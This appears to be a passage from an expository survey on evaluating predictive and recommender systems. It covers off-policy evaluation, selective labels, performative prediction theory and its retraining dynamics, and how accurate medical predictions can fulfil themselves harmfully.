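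Jadidinejad and colleagues found something similar on MovieLens when they compared two recommenders, BPR and WMF, on a standard ranking score:

| Part of the test data | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of ratings | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| The other 1%, covering four very popular films | 0.695 | 0.418 |
| All ratings, ordinary hold-out test | 0.373 | 0.369 |

WMF was significantly better on 99% of the ratings, but BPR won overall because of four films. This shows that a few items, which an earlier system may have promoted heavily, can decide a ranking. It is not strictly Simpson's paradox, because BPR did better on the four films and WMF did better on the rest. Scoring the two groups separately and weighting each score by the group's share of ratings puts WMF ahead.

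MovieLens has no randomised ratings, so it can't show which model is really better. Jadidinejad and colleagues therefore used two datasets in which people had also rated randomly chosen items, and ranked 104 models on both kinds of rating. On Yahoo's music data, the ordinary hold-out ranking agreed with the randomised one at a Kendall's tau of 0.62, compared with 0.64 for inverse propensity weighting and 0.71 for the grouped method. On a small coat-shopping dataset, the figures were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.28. Weighting was not significantly better than no correction on either dataset. But the researchers had to estimate the probabilities used for weighting from each item's number of ratings, and assumed they were the same for every user. The result is therefore good evidence against weighting with estimated probabilities, but only weak evidence about weighting with recorded ones.

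Recorded probabilities can still be too small to use. Criteo, an advertising company, shows people ranked lists of products, and there are so many possible lists that each has a tiny chance of appearing. The weights then vary enormously. A common remedy is to cap them, for example by counting any weight above 100 as 100. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) point out that a cap gives too little weight to the choices a new system makes much more often than the old one, which are the choices its designers hope will be improvements. They wanted to detect a difference of 1%. In one test, keeping the noise below 1% required a cap below about 100, but guaranteeing a bias below 1% required a cap above 10²³.

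Gilotte and colleagues then compared several estimators with the results of 39 live A/B tests. Plain capped weights had a correlation of −0.15 with the live results, so they were useless for predicting them. A version that compensates for the cap separately in each situation reached 0.49 and missed 16% of real improvements, compared with 64% for plain capping. They left out the doubly robust estimator. When about one display in a thousand gets a click, even a perfect prediction of 0.001 gives very little information about which displays will get one, so adding a model hardly reduces the noise.

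Courts and banks may never have chosen some options for certain groups of people. If judges detain every defendant with a certain kind of record, the data contain no outcomes of release for such defendants, so there are no cases to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels for reasons unrelated to hidden information. They propose filling some of the gaps with the decisions on which experts consistently agree, which helps only to the extent that the experts are right.

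Correction is even harder when decisions depended on something the records omit. Suppose a judge tends to release defendants who come to court with a supportive family, and the files don't mention families. The released defendants are then more reliable than detained defendants with similar files. A tester who treats the two groups as equivalent will underestimate the risk of releasing the detained defendants. Choosing whom to release by lottery prevents this error, because the draw cannot depend on anything about the person.

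*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out what a tester can still conclude. If the files contain everything relevant and every kind of person had some chance of release, the data give a single estimate. If judges acted on unrecorded information, the data may give only a range. For example, if judges released 80 of 100 defendants and 8 of those 80 failed to return, between 8 and 28 would have failed to return had the judges released all 100. Such a range is often too wide to settle whether an algorithm would do better than the judges.

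### Large catalogues and chatbots

Researchers are still adapting the methods to systems with huge numbers of options. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, report that technology firms do not routinely log the probability of each choice, because calculating it takes a lot of computation when the catalogue is large. A chatbot has an effectively infinite number of possible replies, and the probability of any exact reply is tiny.

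Athey and colleagues propose also logging one item that the system could have shown but did not, and how likely that item was relative to the one shown. Suppose a chatbot gives a friendly reply when it might have given a terse one. If the log holds both replies and their relative odds, the exchange is an experiment on one person, and averaging over many such exchanges estimates how friendliness affects an outcome such as how long people keep chatting. This works even if something unrecorded about users influences both the replies they get and how they react. The estimate includes the effects of whatever else tends to accompany friendliness in that chatbot's replies, so it does not isolate the effect of tone. Generating the second reply doubles the computation for the exchange, though a developer can do it later and for only a sample of exchanges.

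*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) applies the older estimators to language models. It uses people's rankings of one model's replies to estimate how well another model would match their preferences. Weighting each ordered list of replies gave very noisy estimates. If people's preferences depend only on which replies they see, not their order, a tester can weight the set of replies instead. A set is always at least as likely as any one ordering of it, so the weights are smaller. In simulations with seven possible replies, a doubly robust version of the set-based estimator did best.

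### When a new policy changes how readers respond

These methods all estimate how people would respond if their reactions stayed the same as in the log. If readers of the news app tired of science after seeing it at the top on every visit, and its click rate fell to 8%, below sport's 10%, the corrected estimate of 0.20 would have led the team to pick the wrong policy.

The team would not have found the error by collecting a larger log. With 100,000 visits, the standard error for science would fall from 0.044 to 0.0044, and the team would be more confident in the same wrong number. The derivation of the weights used the same click rate μ for the old and new policies, although the rate may depend on the policy. The formal theory of performative prediction starts from the premise that people's behaviour can depend on the system in use.

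Li and colleagues ran into the same problem at Yahoo. On the live page a winning article stayed at the top for a while, so visitors saw it repeatedly, while those in the random log mostly saw a different article each time. Li and colleagues thought people might be less likely to click an article the more often they had seen it, which would break the assumption behind their proof, so they counted consecutive views of the same article as one. The close match between replay and live results is therefore good evidence that random logs can correct for exposure, but it isn't evidence about fatigue, which the comparison left out.

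Using only recent records does not solve the problem either. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, study tastes that change over time. If a policy's true value can change by at most *k* from one visit to the next, the bias of ordinary weighting over *t* visits can be as large as *k*(*t* − 1)/2, so a longer log can make the estimate worse. Averaging over only the latest τ visits limits the bias to *k*(τ − 1)/2 but makes the estimate noisier. This works for drift that the policy does not cause, but even the latest records come from the old app, so they contain no fatigue caused by the new one.

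The strongest reply comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of choices. A tester can treat a reader's whole series of visits as one unit, and give it a weight equal to the product of the weights for each choice:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{p(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here *h* is everything the reader has seen and done before visit *t*, and π is the probability that the new policy makes the logged choice. A few readers will by chance have seen science on every visit. If they tired of it, their clicks will reflect that, and the weighted average of such series of visits gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's value, including the effect of fatigue.

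The cost is in data. The chance of an unbroken run of science shrinks tenfold with every further visit. Out of a million readers, the expected number with such a run is:

| Visits in a row | App shows science 10% of the time | App shows science 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 1 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 977 |

If fatigue sets in after ten visits, the original log would have to cover about ten billion readers to contain one useful case. Equal odds would make the problem manageable, but the company would have had to choose them in advance and accept the loss of clicks. Li and colleagues note that more efficient methods are possible when each choice is separate, because the tester doesn't have to work out which earlier choice caused a later result.

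Testers can make the correction easier by making assumptions. They might assume that only the last three visits affect a reader's interest, which keeps the products short, or fit a model of how interest changes after each article and run the new policy on that model. If fatigue builds up over months, the first shortcut will miss it. The second depends on how well the model predicts the behaviour of readers who see science every day, and the log has almost none of them. The team could also randomise once per reader, rather than at every visit, and show a few thousand people science throughout. That would measure the fatigue directly, but it is a randomised trial that applies the new policy to real readers.

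## The view that predictions change what they predict

The news app's readers, who might tire of science if they saw it every day, are an example of a problem that economists encountered a century ago. People who have read a forecast may behave differently from the people in the forecaster's data, who had not read it. Researchers who hold this view judge a model by how people behave after its release, and they have developed a mathematical theory of what makes a model good when its predictions change behaviour.

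### Morgenstern's doubt and the answers of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out his reasoning. If a forecast has enough authority and reach, firms and investors act on it, and their actions change the outcome. An eclipse, by contrast, happens whether or not anyone predicts it. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out too, and the reasoning continues without end.

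A prediction can be self-defeating, meaning that it makes itself less likely to come true, as when a navigation service reports that a road is quiet and drivers fill it. It can also be self-fulfilling, meaning that it makes itself more likely to come true, as when a video site displays a video prominently because it predicts that the visitor will like it.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a self-defeating and a self-fulfilling prediction in hospitals. In the first, a model flags patients who are likely to be readmitted, and the hospital gives them follow-up care that prevents some of the readmissions. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. Testing either model on the hospital's later records would give a misleading score. The readmission model's predictions would be counted as wrong for every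 patient the follow-up care kept out of hospital, while the mortality model's would be counted as right for patients who might have lived with treatment.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani replied to the claim that public forecasts of social events must fail. They distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true after people reacted to it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the trailing one. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome.

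The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Let *p* be the published forecast and *R*(*p*) the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1, and consider the gap between them:

$$g(p)=R(p)-p$$

At *p* = 0 the gap cannot be negative, because the outcome is at least 0. At *p* = 1 it cannot be positive, because the outcome is at most 1. If *R* is continuous, the gap is too, so it must be zero for at least one *p* from 0 to 1. At that *p*, the outcome equals the forecast.

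A correct public forecast may not exist if people's response to forecasts is discontinuous. Suppose every driver avoids a road once the forecast chance of a jam reaches 50%. The road then jams after any lower forecast and stays clear after any forecast of 50% or more, so every forecast is wrong, and forecasts of 0% and 100% are furthest off. Real drivers switch at different points, which smooths the response. Still, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) later made a more modest claim in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version in principle.

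### Two invented forecasts

People can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing how to find it. Many companies would simply retrain their model on the newest data, and two invented examples show what can happen when they do.

In one example, a navigation app forecasts the chance *p* of a jam on a bridge. Before the app existed, the bridge jammed on 80% of mornings. Drivers who see a high forecast stay away, so the chance of a jam after publication is 0.8 − 0.6*p*. A forecast of 0.8 would score best in a test on the old records, but publishing it cuts the rate of jams to 0.32. The company retrains on the new records and publishes 0.32, which brings drivers back and raises the rate to 0.608.

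In one example, a lender forecasts the share *p* of borrowers who will default, and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. At the basic interest rate, 20% of borrowers default. Higher interest makes repayment harder, so the share who default becomes 0.2 + 0.7*p*.

| Round | Jam forecast | Jams that follow | Error | Default forecast | Defaults that follow | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
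| 1 | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.480 | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.608 | 0.288 | 0.340 | 0.438 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.435 | 0.173 | 0.438 | 0.507 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.104 | 0.507 | 0.555 | 0.048 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

Retraining drives the error to zero in both cases. A lender who watched only the error would see steady progress while the lender's own forecasts raised the default rate from 20% to 67%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that forecasters can always make predictions that are accurate in a statistical sense, however people react, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

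Retraining also addresses a practical objection to the 1954 proofs. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that they require the forecaster to know the whole function *R*, including how far people believe the forecast. If only half the drivers paid attention to the app, the chance of a jam would be 0.8 − 0.3*p*, and the correct forecast would be about 0.62. A company that retrains would reach that number without knowing how many drivers paid attention. But retraining might not always settle on a stable forecast. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension of the theory to farm prices in which imperfect public forecasts kept the market from ever reaching equilibrium.

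### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought these ideas to machine learning and gave the field its name. Prediction is performative when using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. The economists had studied one central forecast of one outcome, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person. The model may also be unable to predict perfectly even when its predictions are kept private, and using it can change people's recorded characteristics as well as their outcomes.

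The main device is the distribution map. Let θ stand for the model's internal numbers. The map assigns to each θ a distribution *D*(θ), which describes the data that people generate once that model is in use. The model's expected loss after deployment, called its performative risk, is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where *z* is one person's data and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. In ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed distribution, so changing the model changes only the penalties. Here it changes the data as well.

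There are then two ways to define the best model. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A company that retrained a stable model on fresh data would get the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment:

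$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

These can be different models. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to an invented shop with two equally large groups of customers. When the shop's model predicts 50% for everyone, 70% of group A and 30% of group B buy a product. A new model predicts 50% + θ for group A and 50% − θ for group B. The shop promotes the product more to people with higher predictions, so group A's buying rate becomes 70% + θ/5 and group B's becomes 30% − θ/5.

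The best model on the old records predicts 70% and 30%. After deployment, group A buys at a rate of 74%, so the model is slightly wrong. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and those are exactly the rates that follow. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, and the rates that follow are 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too extreme by six or seven points, but they make customers' behaviour more predictable, and under squared error that gain outweighs the loss from the inaccuracy.

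The shop can easily check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and seeing whether a new model trained on those data does any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because such data describe customers reacting to the stable model, so the shop could never learn from them that a better model exists. To recognise an optimal model, the shop would need to know how every alternative would perform once deployed.

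### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining leads to a stable model. It depends on how strongly people react, which they call sensitivity. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

$$W\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

Here *W* is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. A small ε means similar models produce similar data.

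The condition also requires that the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters change by at most β when a data point moves by one unit. The loss must also be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere and so has a single minimum. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model.

The proof follows two different models through one round of retraining:

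1. If the models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce are at most ε*d* apart.
2. The slopes of the average loss on those two datasets then differ by at most βε*d*.
3. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, that difference can move its minimum by at most βε*d*/γ. The retrained models are therefore at most (εβ/γ)*d* apart.

If εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings any two models closer together, and a standard theorem of Stefan Banach guarantees that such a process has exactly one fixed point. That point is the stable model. After *k* rounds, the distance that remains is at most

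$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{PS}\rVert\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert$$

With squared error, β and γ are equal in the two invented forecasts, so the ratio is the strength of the reaction: 0.6 for the drivers and 0.7 for the borrowers. Each error in the table is 0.6 or 0.7 times the one before. If the drivers' reaction had a strength of 1.2, a forecast of 0.5 could still be correct, but retraining would move other forecasts away from it. A forecast of 0.6 would lead to 0.38, then 0.644, then 0.327, each farther from 0.5 than the last. For the drivers who all switch at 50%, a case that Perdomo and colleagues also use, no ε is large enough to bound the reaction, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

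A weak reaction to the model's predictions does not by itself ensure that retraining settles. Suppose the model is a single number between −1 and 1, the outcome is always a hundredth of the deployed number, and the loss is the outcome multiplied by the model's number. When the company deploys 1, the outcome is 0.01, and the lowest loss on those data comes from −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome −0.01, so retraining returns to 1. Because the loss is a straight line with no curvature, its minimum is at one end of the range, and retraining keeps switching between −1 and 1 however weak the reaction is.

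Perdomo and colleagues also show that, when the loss is strongly convex, every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Retraining is therefore a reasonable way to look for a good model if people react weakly. If they react strongly, stable and optimal models can be far apart, and searching directly for an optimal model is hard because the performative risk may not have a single minimum even when the ordinary loss does.

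The paper tests these results only in a simulation. It uses real credit records, but simulated applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, without becoming more likely to repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the details were hard to change and failed to settle when they were very easy to change. The simulation confirms the mathematics under the assumed behaviour, but gives no evidence of how real applicants behave.

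### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts. If φ is the model that was in use when the existing records were made, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\varphi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\varphi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

where Risk(θ, *D*) is the average loss of θ on data from *D*. A company can lower the first part by learning, which means describing people's existing behaviour better. It can lower the second by steering, which means changing their behaviour so that they become easier to predict.

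An ordinary hold-out test estimates only the first part. For the shop's three models, the split comes out as follows:

| Model | Prediction for group A | Squared error on old records | Change from steering | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on old records | 70% | 0.210 | −0.016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 0.213 | −0.025 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 0.228 | −0.044 | 0.183 |

The offline ranking is the exact reverse of the ranking in use. As with Schmitt's forecasters, more data of the same kind would not correct it.

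The second part can also be positive. A forecast that gives a jam a probability of 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.16 on the old records and about 0.45 after publication. Schmitt's feedback gap for financial forecasts is the same quantity when nobody acted on a forecast while the records were made. Inverse propensity weighting can recover the part that comes from people's immediate responses, but seldom the part that builds up over many visits.

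Two video sites could report the same fall in prediction error, one because it had modeled its viewers better and the other because it had narrowed what they watch. The error alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Performative power

A company can steer people only if its choices affect them. Morgenstern had already noticed that a single dominant forecast would have more influence than several competing ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence, called performative power:

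$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\big]$$

*U* is the set of a service's users, and *F* is the set of changes the company could make to its algorithm. For each user *u*, *z*(*u*) is their current data and *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) is what their data would be after change *f*. For each change, the formula averages the size of the difference between the two over all users, and then it takes the largest of these averages. An investigator can choose what to measure, such as clicks, purchases or a seller's income.

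If none of the models under consideration would change people's data, the steering part is zero and an offline score on a large enough sample ranks them correctly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a company in this position to a small trader who has to accept the market price. More generally, under certain regularity conditions, performative power limits how much a company could gain by steering in addition to learning.

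In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power. Personalised predictions increase that power, and alternatives for users reduce it. If two companies offer perfectly interchangeable services, neither has any. Real services are seldom that interchangeable, so this last result is more useful as a check that the definition is sensible than as a forecast for actual markets.

An investigator who measures the effect of any one change has a lower limit on the company's power, since the definition takes the largest effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with the European Commission's case over Google's treatment of rival price-comparison sites. They start from an online experiment in which consistently moving the top search result down cut its clicks by as much as 66%. They then suppose that a comparison site gets 80% of its visits from Google, that it ranks in the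 top two for 70% of those, and that the average effect there is four fifths of 66%:

$$0.8\times0.7\times0.8\times0.66\approx0.30$$

On these figures, Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic through ranking alone. Only the 66% comes from the experiment, so the result merely illustrates the method. Local influence and market share both matter, because a search engine that sent the site 8% of its visits could influence only 3% of its traffic with the same change.

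### Is the distribution map ever known?

The theory depends on the distribution map, and critics object that hardly anyone knows their own. In their February 2026 survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues say they know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To build such a dataset, a company would have to deploy many models and keep the data that followed each one. This could be very expensive or unethical, and the dataset would cover only the models the company had tried.

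Researchers mostly take an ordinary dataset and add an invented rule for how people react. The most common rule assumes that people are fully informed and alter their details whenever they would gain more than they lose, as in the credit simulation. Real applicants rarely know a bank's exact model, and some do not try to influence it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that under the standard version of this rule, stable models cease to exist if even a small fraction of people don't act strategically. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) similarly objects that every method then available for finding optimal models needed strong assumptions about how people respond.

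Retraining does not need the map, only the data that follow each deployment, but each round affects real people. The lender in the invented example would go through several rounds of extra defaults before reaching a stable forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated retraining practical only where new data are easy to obtain, which in their classification means in a simulation.

A company can also reject some candidate models without deploying them by adding a margin for feedback to an offline score, much as Schmitt does. If the current model has a loss of 0.20 in use and a candidate has a loss of 0.30 on the same data, people's reactions would have to lower the candidate's loss by more than 0.10 for it to do better. The company can rule that out only if it has a trustworthy limit on sensitivity.

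A company can also estimate the map by deploying a varied set of models and fitting a fairly simple formula for how people react to them. It then picks the model that would do best if the formula were right. More data will not correct a wrong formula, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite theoretical work in which an imperfect formula beats assumption-free methods when data are scarce, because those methods learn extremely slowly for models with many parameters.

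*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deployment as an intervention whose effects statisticians can estimate. The system's operator records each prediction along with the person's characteristics and eventual outcome, then trains a second model that uses the prediction as an extra input. If a school's system has given different risk scores to pupils with the same records, comparing their later results shows the effect of the scores. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that this works if the earlier system randomised its predictions appropriately, and in some other cases, such as when it gave only a few distinct scores. It can fail if each prediction was a smooth, fixed function of the pupil's characteristics, because pupils with different scores then always differ in other ways too, and statisticians cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of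 those differences.

The problem becomes easier still if a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns, an assumption researchers call outcome performativity. Once a school knows each pupil's chance of graduating with and without a warning, it can work out the better choice for each pupil separately. It can also revise which errors matter most without collecting new data. But the assumption is wrong if the school has a fixed number of tutors, because a warning about one pupil then takes help from another.

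### People who react slowly

The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution of data, whatever was in use before and however long people have had to adjust. Drivers may settle into a new pattern within hours of a change in a navigation app, but loan applicants may need years to learn what a bank rewards.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which today's data depend on yesterday's as well as on the current model. In a simple version, a fraction λ of the population stays as it was in each period and the rest respond to the model:

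$$Q_t=\lambda\,Q_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,D(\theta_t)$$

where *Q*<sub>*t*</sub> is the distribution of the data in period *t*. If half the drivers adjust each week after the navigation app starts to publish 0.8, the rate of jams falls from 0.80 to 0.56, then 0.44 and 0.38, on its way to 0.32. An evaluator who stopped after one week would record 0.56 and underestimate the reaction by half.

Retraining also converges in these extended models under conditions similar to the original ones, so the lack of memory is a limitation of the first version rather than a fatal flaw in the approach. But if people take years to adjust, a company that learns only from real deployments may need decades to find a good model, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to this practical problem.

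### Does the definition cover too much?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conjecture that every significant social prediction problem is performative to some degree. Kehrenberg and colleagues see this breadth as a weakness, because the definition of performative prediction includes problems that its methods should not be used to solve. For example, voters may react to an election forecast, and a pollster could model their reaction and adjust the forecast so that it comes true. Kehrenberg and colleagues would advise against this because they want election forecasts to be simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters.

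Other cases have simpler remedies. A navigation service has years of traffic records, including many mornings when drivers were already reacting to its advice, and could use them to predict how a small side road fills up. It could also offer several routes and let drivers choose at random. Neither remedy requires searching for a stable point, so Kehrenberg and colleagues ask whether researchers could narrow the definition to the problems for which their methods are the best choice.

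Performative power gives part of an answer because it measures how performative a system is. A weather app and a dominant search engine may both influence their users, but only the search engine has much to gain from steering them. The measure does not determine when a company should use its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also acknowledge that the theory, though broad, leaves some things out, including what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people creates and changes the categories themselves.

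### What researchers have tried on real systems

Most of the field's work on real systems measures people's reactions. The search experiment used a browser extension to rearrange results for real users, so outside researchers could estimate the influence of ranking without Google's cooperation. In Wisconsin, researchers applied the method of predicting from predictions to a statewide system that warns schools which pupils may drop out. If the warnings led to effective help, a higher predicted risk should have reduced the chance of dropping out among otherwise similar pupils.

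There is much less evidence for the methods for finding stable or optimal models. Kehrenberg and colleagues found few real-world experiments in the field, and the two studies they name as having used real data did not release that data. Almost all the rest relied on simulated reactions. Companies retrain their models all the time, but a company that does not both record and vary its predictions cannot tell whether its error is falling because the model has learned to predict better or because its predictions are steering the outcomes.

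## The view that acting on an accurate prediction can be wrong

The lender whose forecasts pushed the default rate from 20% to 67% ended up with perfectly accurate forecasts. People who hold this view take such cases to show that accuracy is not enough to justify a system, even when a company measures it after deployment. The philosophical article *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that a prediction that makes itself true should not count as faultless just because it came true.

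Suppose a model correctly predicts that an elderly patient will be back in hospital within a month. The hospital may have no way to prevent it. Or weekly visits from a nurse would prevent it, but the patient does not want a nurse in the house. Anyone judging the system therefore needs to ask whether the prediction is right, whether any action would help, and whether the patient wants that action taken. A hold-out test checks only whether the prediction is right.

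### A model whose accuracy rises as patients die

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) examines models that help doctors decide whom to treat. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would benefit no longer receive it, while the centre continues to treat patients it does not help.

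In an invented example of what happens to the model's score, 100 patients have slow tumours, 100 have fast ones, and survival means being alive after six months.

| Policy | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | All survivors | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60 | 10 | 70 | 0.77 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model separates people who have an outcome from people who do not. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deaths that were from fast ones:

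$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{60}{100}+\tfrac{60}{100}\right)=0.60\qquad\qquad \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{60}{70}+\tfrac{90}{130}\right)\approx 0.77$$

Thirty more patients die, and the AUC rises because they all belong to the group for which the model predicted worse survival.

Another common check is calibration: whether, for example, 40% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% do survive. The model would fail this check, because only 10% of the patients with fast tumours now survive. The usual advice is then to update the model. The updated model would predict 10%, pass the check and seem to give doctors an even better reason to withhold treatment. In performative prediction, such a model is called stable.

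Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed anyone's chances. For any group *x*, the change in survival is

$$\mu_{\text{after}}(x)-\mu_{\text{before}}(x)=\big(\pi_{\text{after}}(x)-\pi_{\text{before}}(x)\big)\big(s_1(x)-s_0(x)\big)$$

μ is the group's survival rate, π is 1 if doctors treat the group and 0 if not, and *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>0</sub> are the survival rates with and without treatment. For fast tumours, the right side is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.30. If the same predictions are calibrated at both times, the left side is zero, so either doctors treat the group as they did before or the treatment doesn't affect its survival rate.

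### When a fall in accuracy is good news

A clinic can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that helps patients because its AUC has fallen. Suppose a model sorts a clinic's patients into 100 at high risk and 100 at low risk. Without a preventive drug, 30 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients have heart attacks each year. The clinic starts giving the drug to the high-risk group, whose heart attacks fall to 15. The total drops from 40 to 25, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups now have more similar outcomes.

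What a change in AUC means therefore depends on what doctors did before and on whom they now treat. For a rise, van Amsterdam and colleagues find:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Doctors used to treat everyone | Doctors used to treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | The model did harm | The model helped |
| Patients with the highest predicted risk | The model helped | The model did harm |

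A fall means the reverse. This holds whatever the model's AUC on the historical data, so a high score in a hold-out test does not protect against harm. In the group's simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

The proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients, an unchanging mix of patients, and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals rarely fit that description, and the work used no patient data, so it shows that such harm is possible but not how common it is. It still reveals a gap in official guidance. The American and European drug regulators both recommend monitoring medical AI after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues say the regulators' guidance focuses on predictive performance.

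### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

Doctors face a real version of this problem with patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. When tests suggest that a patient will not recover, doctors and relatives often decide to withdraw life support. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, accept that this decision can be highly reasonable. But they are concerned that researchers cannot learn from these cases how often the tests are wrong, because the patient dies whether or not the tests were right.

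New tests can inherit the errors of old ones. Suppose an algorithm that reads brain waves correctly predicts that a patient would wake up, but an established test wrongly indicates that she would not, and doctors withdraw treatment because of it. Her record will count against the algorithm and in favour of the established test. Hiding the algorithm's output from her doctors would keep its predictions from becoming self-fulfilling, but it would not prevent this error. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported such blinding.

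In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) estimated how many patients might have recovered by asking 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at one American centre. The patients had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest when doctors might have limited their care. Three or four experts discussed each case, then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases at least one expert put that chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% they all did. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, but all the experts reviewing a case did so for only 18 patients. These estimates are opinions from experts who knew that the patients had died. A family might also reasonably decline treatment that has a 1% chance of success.

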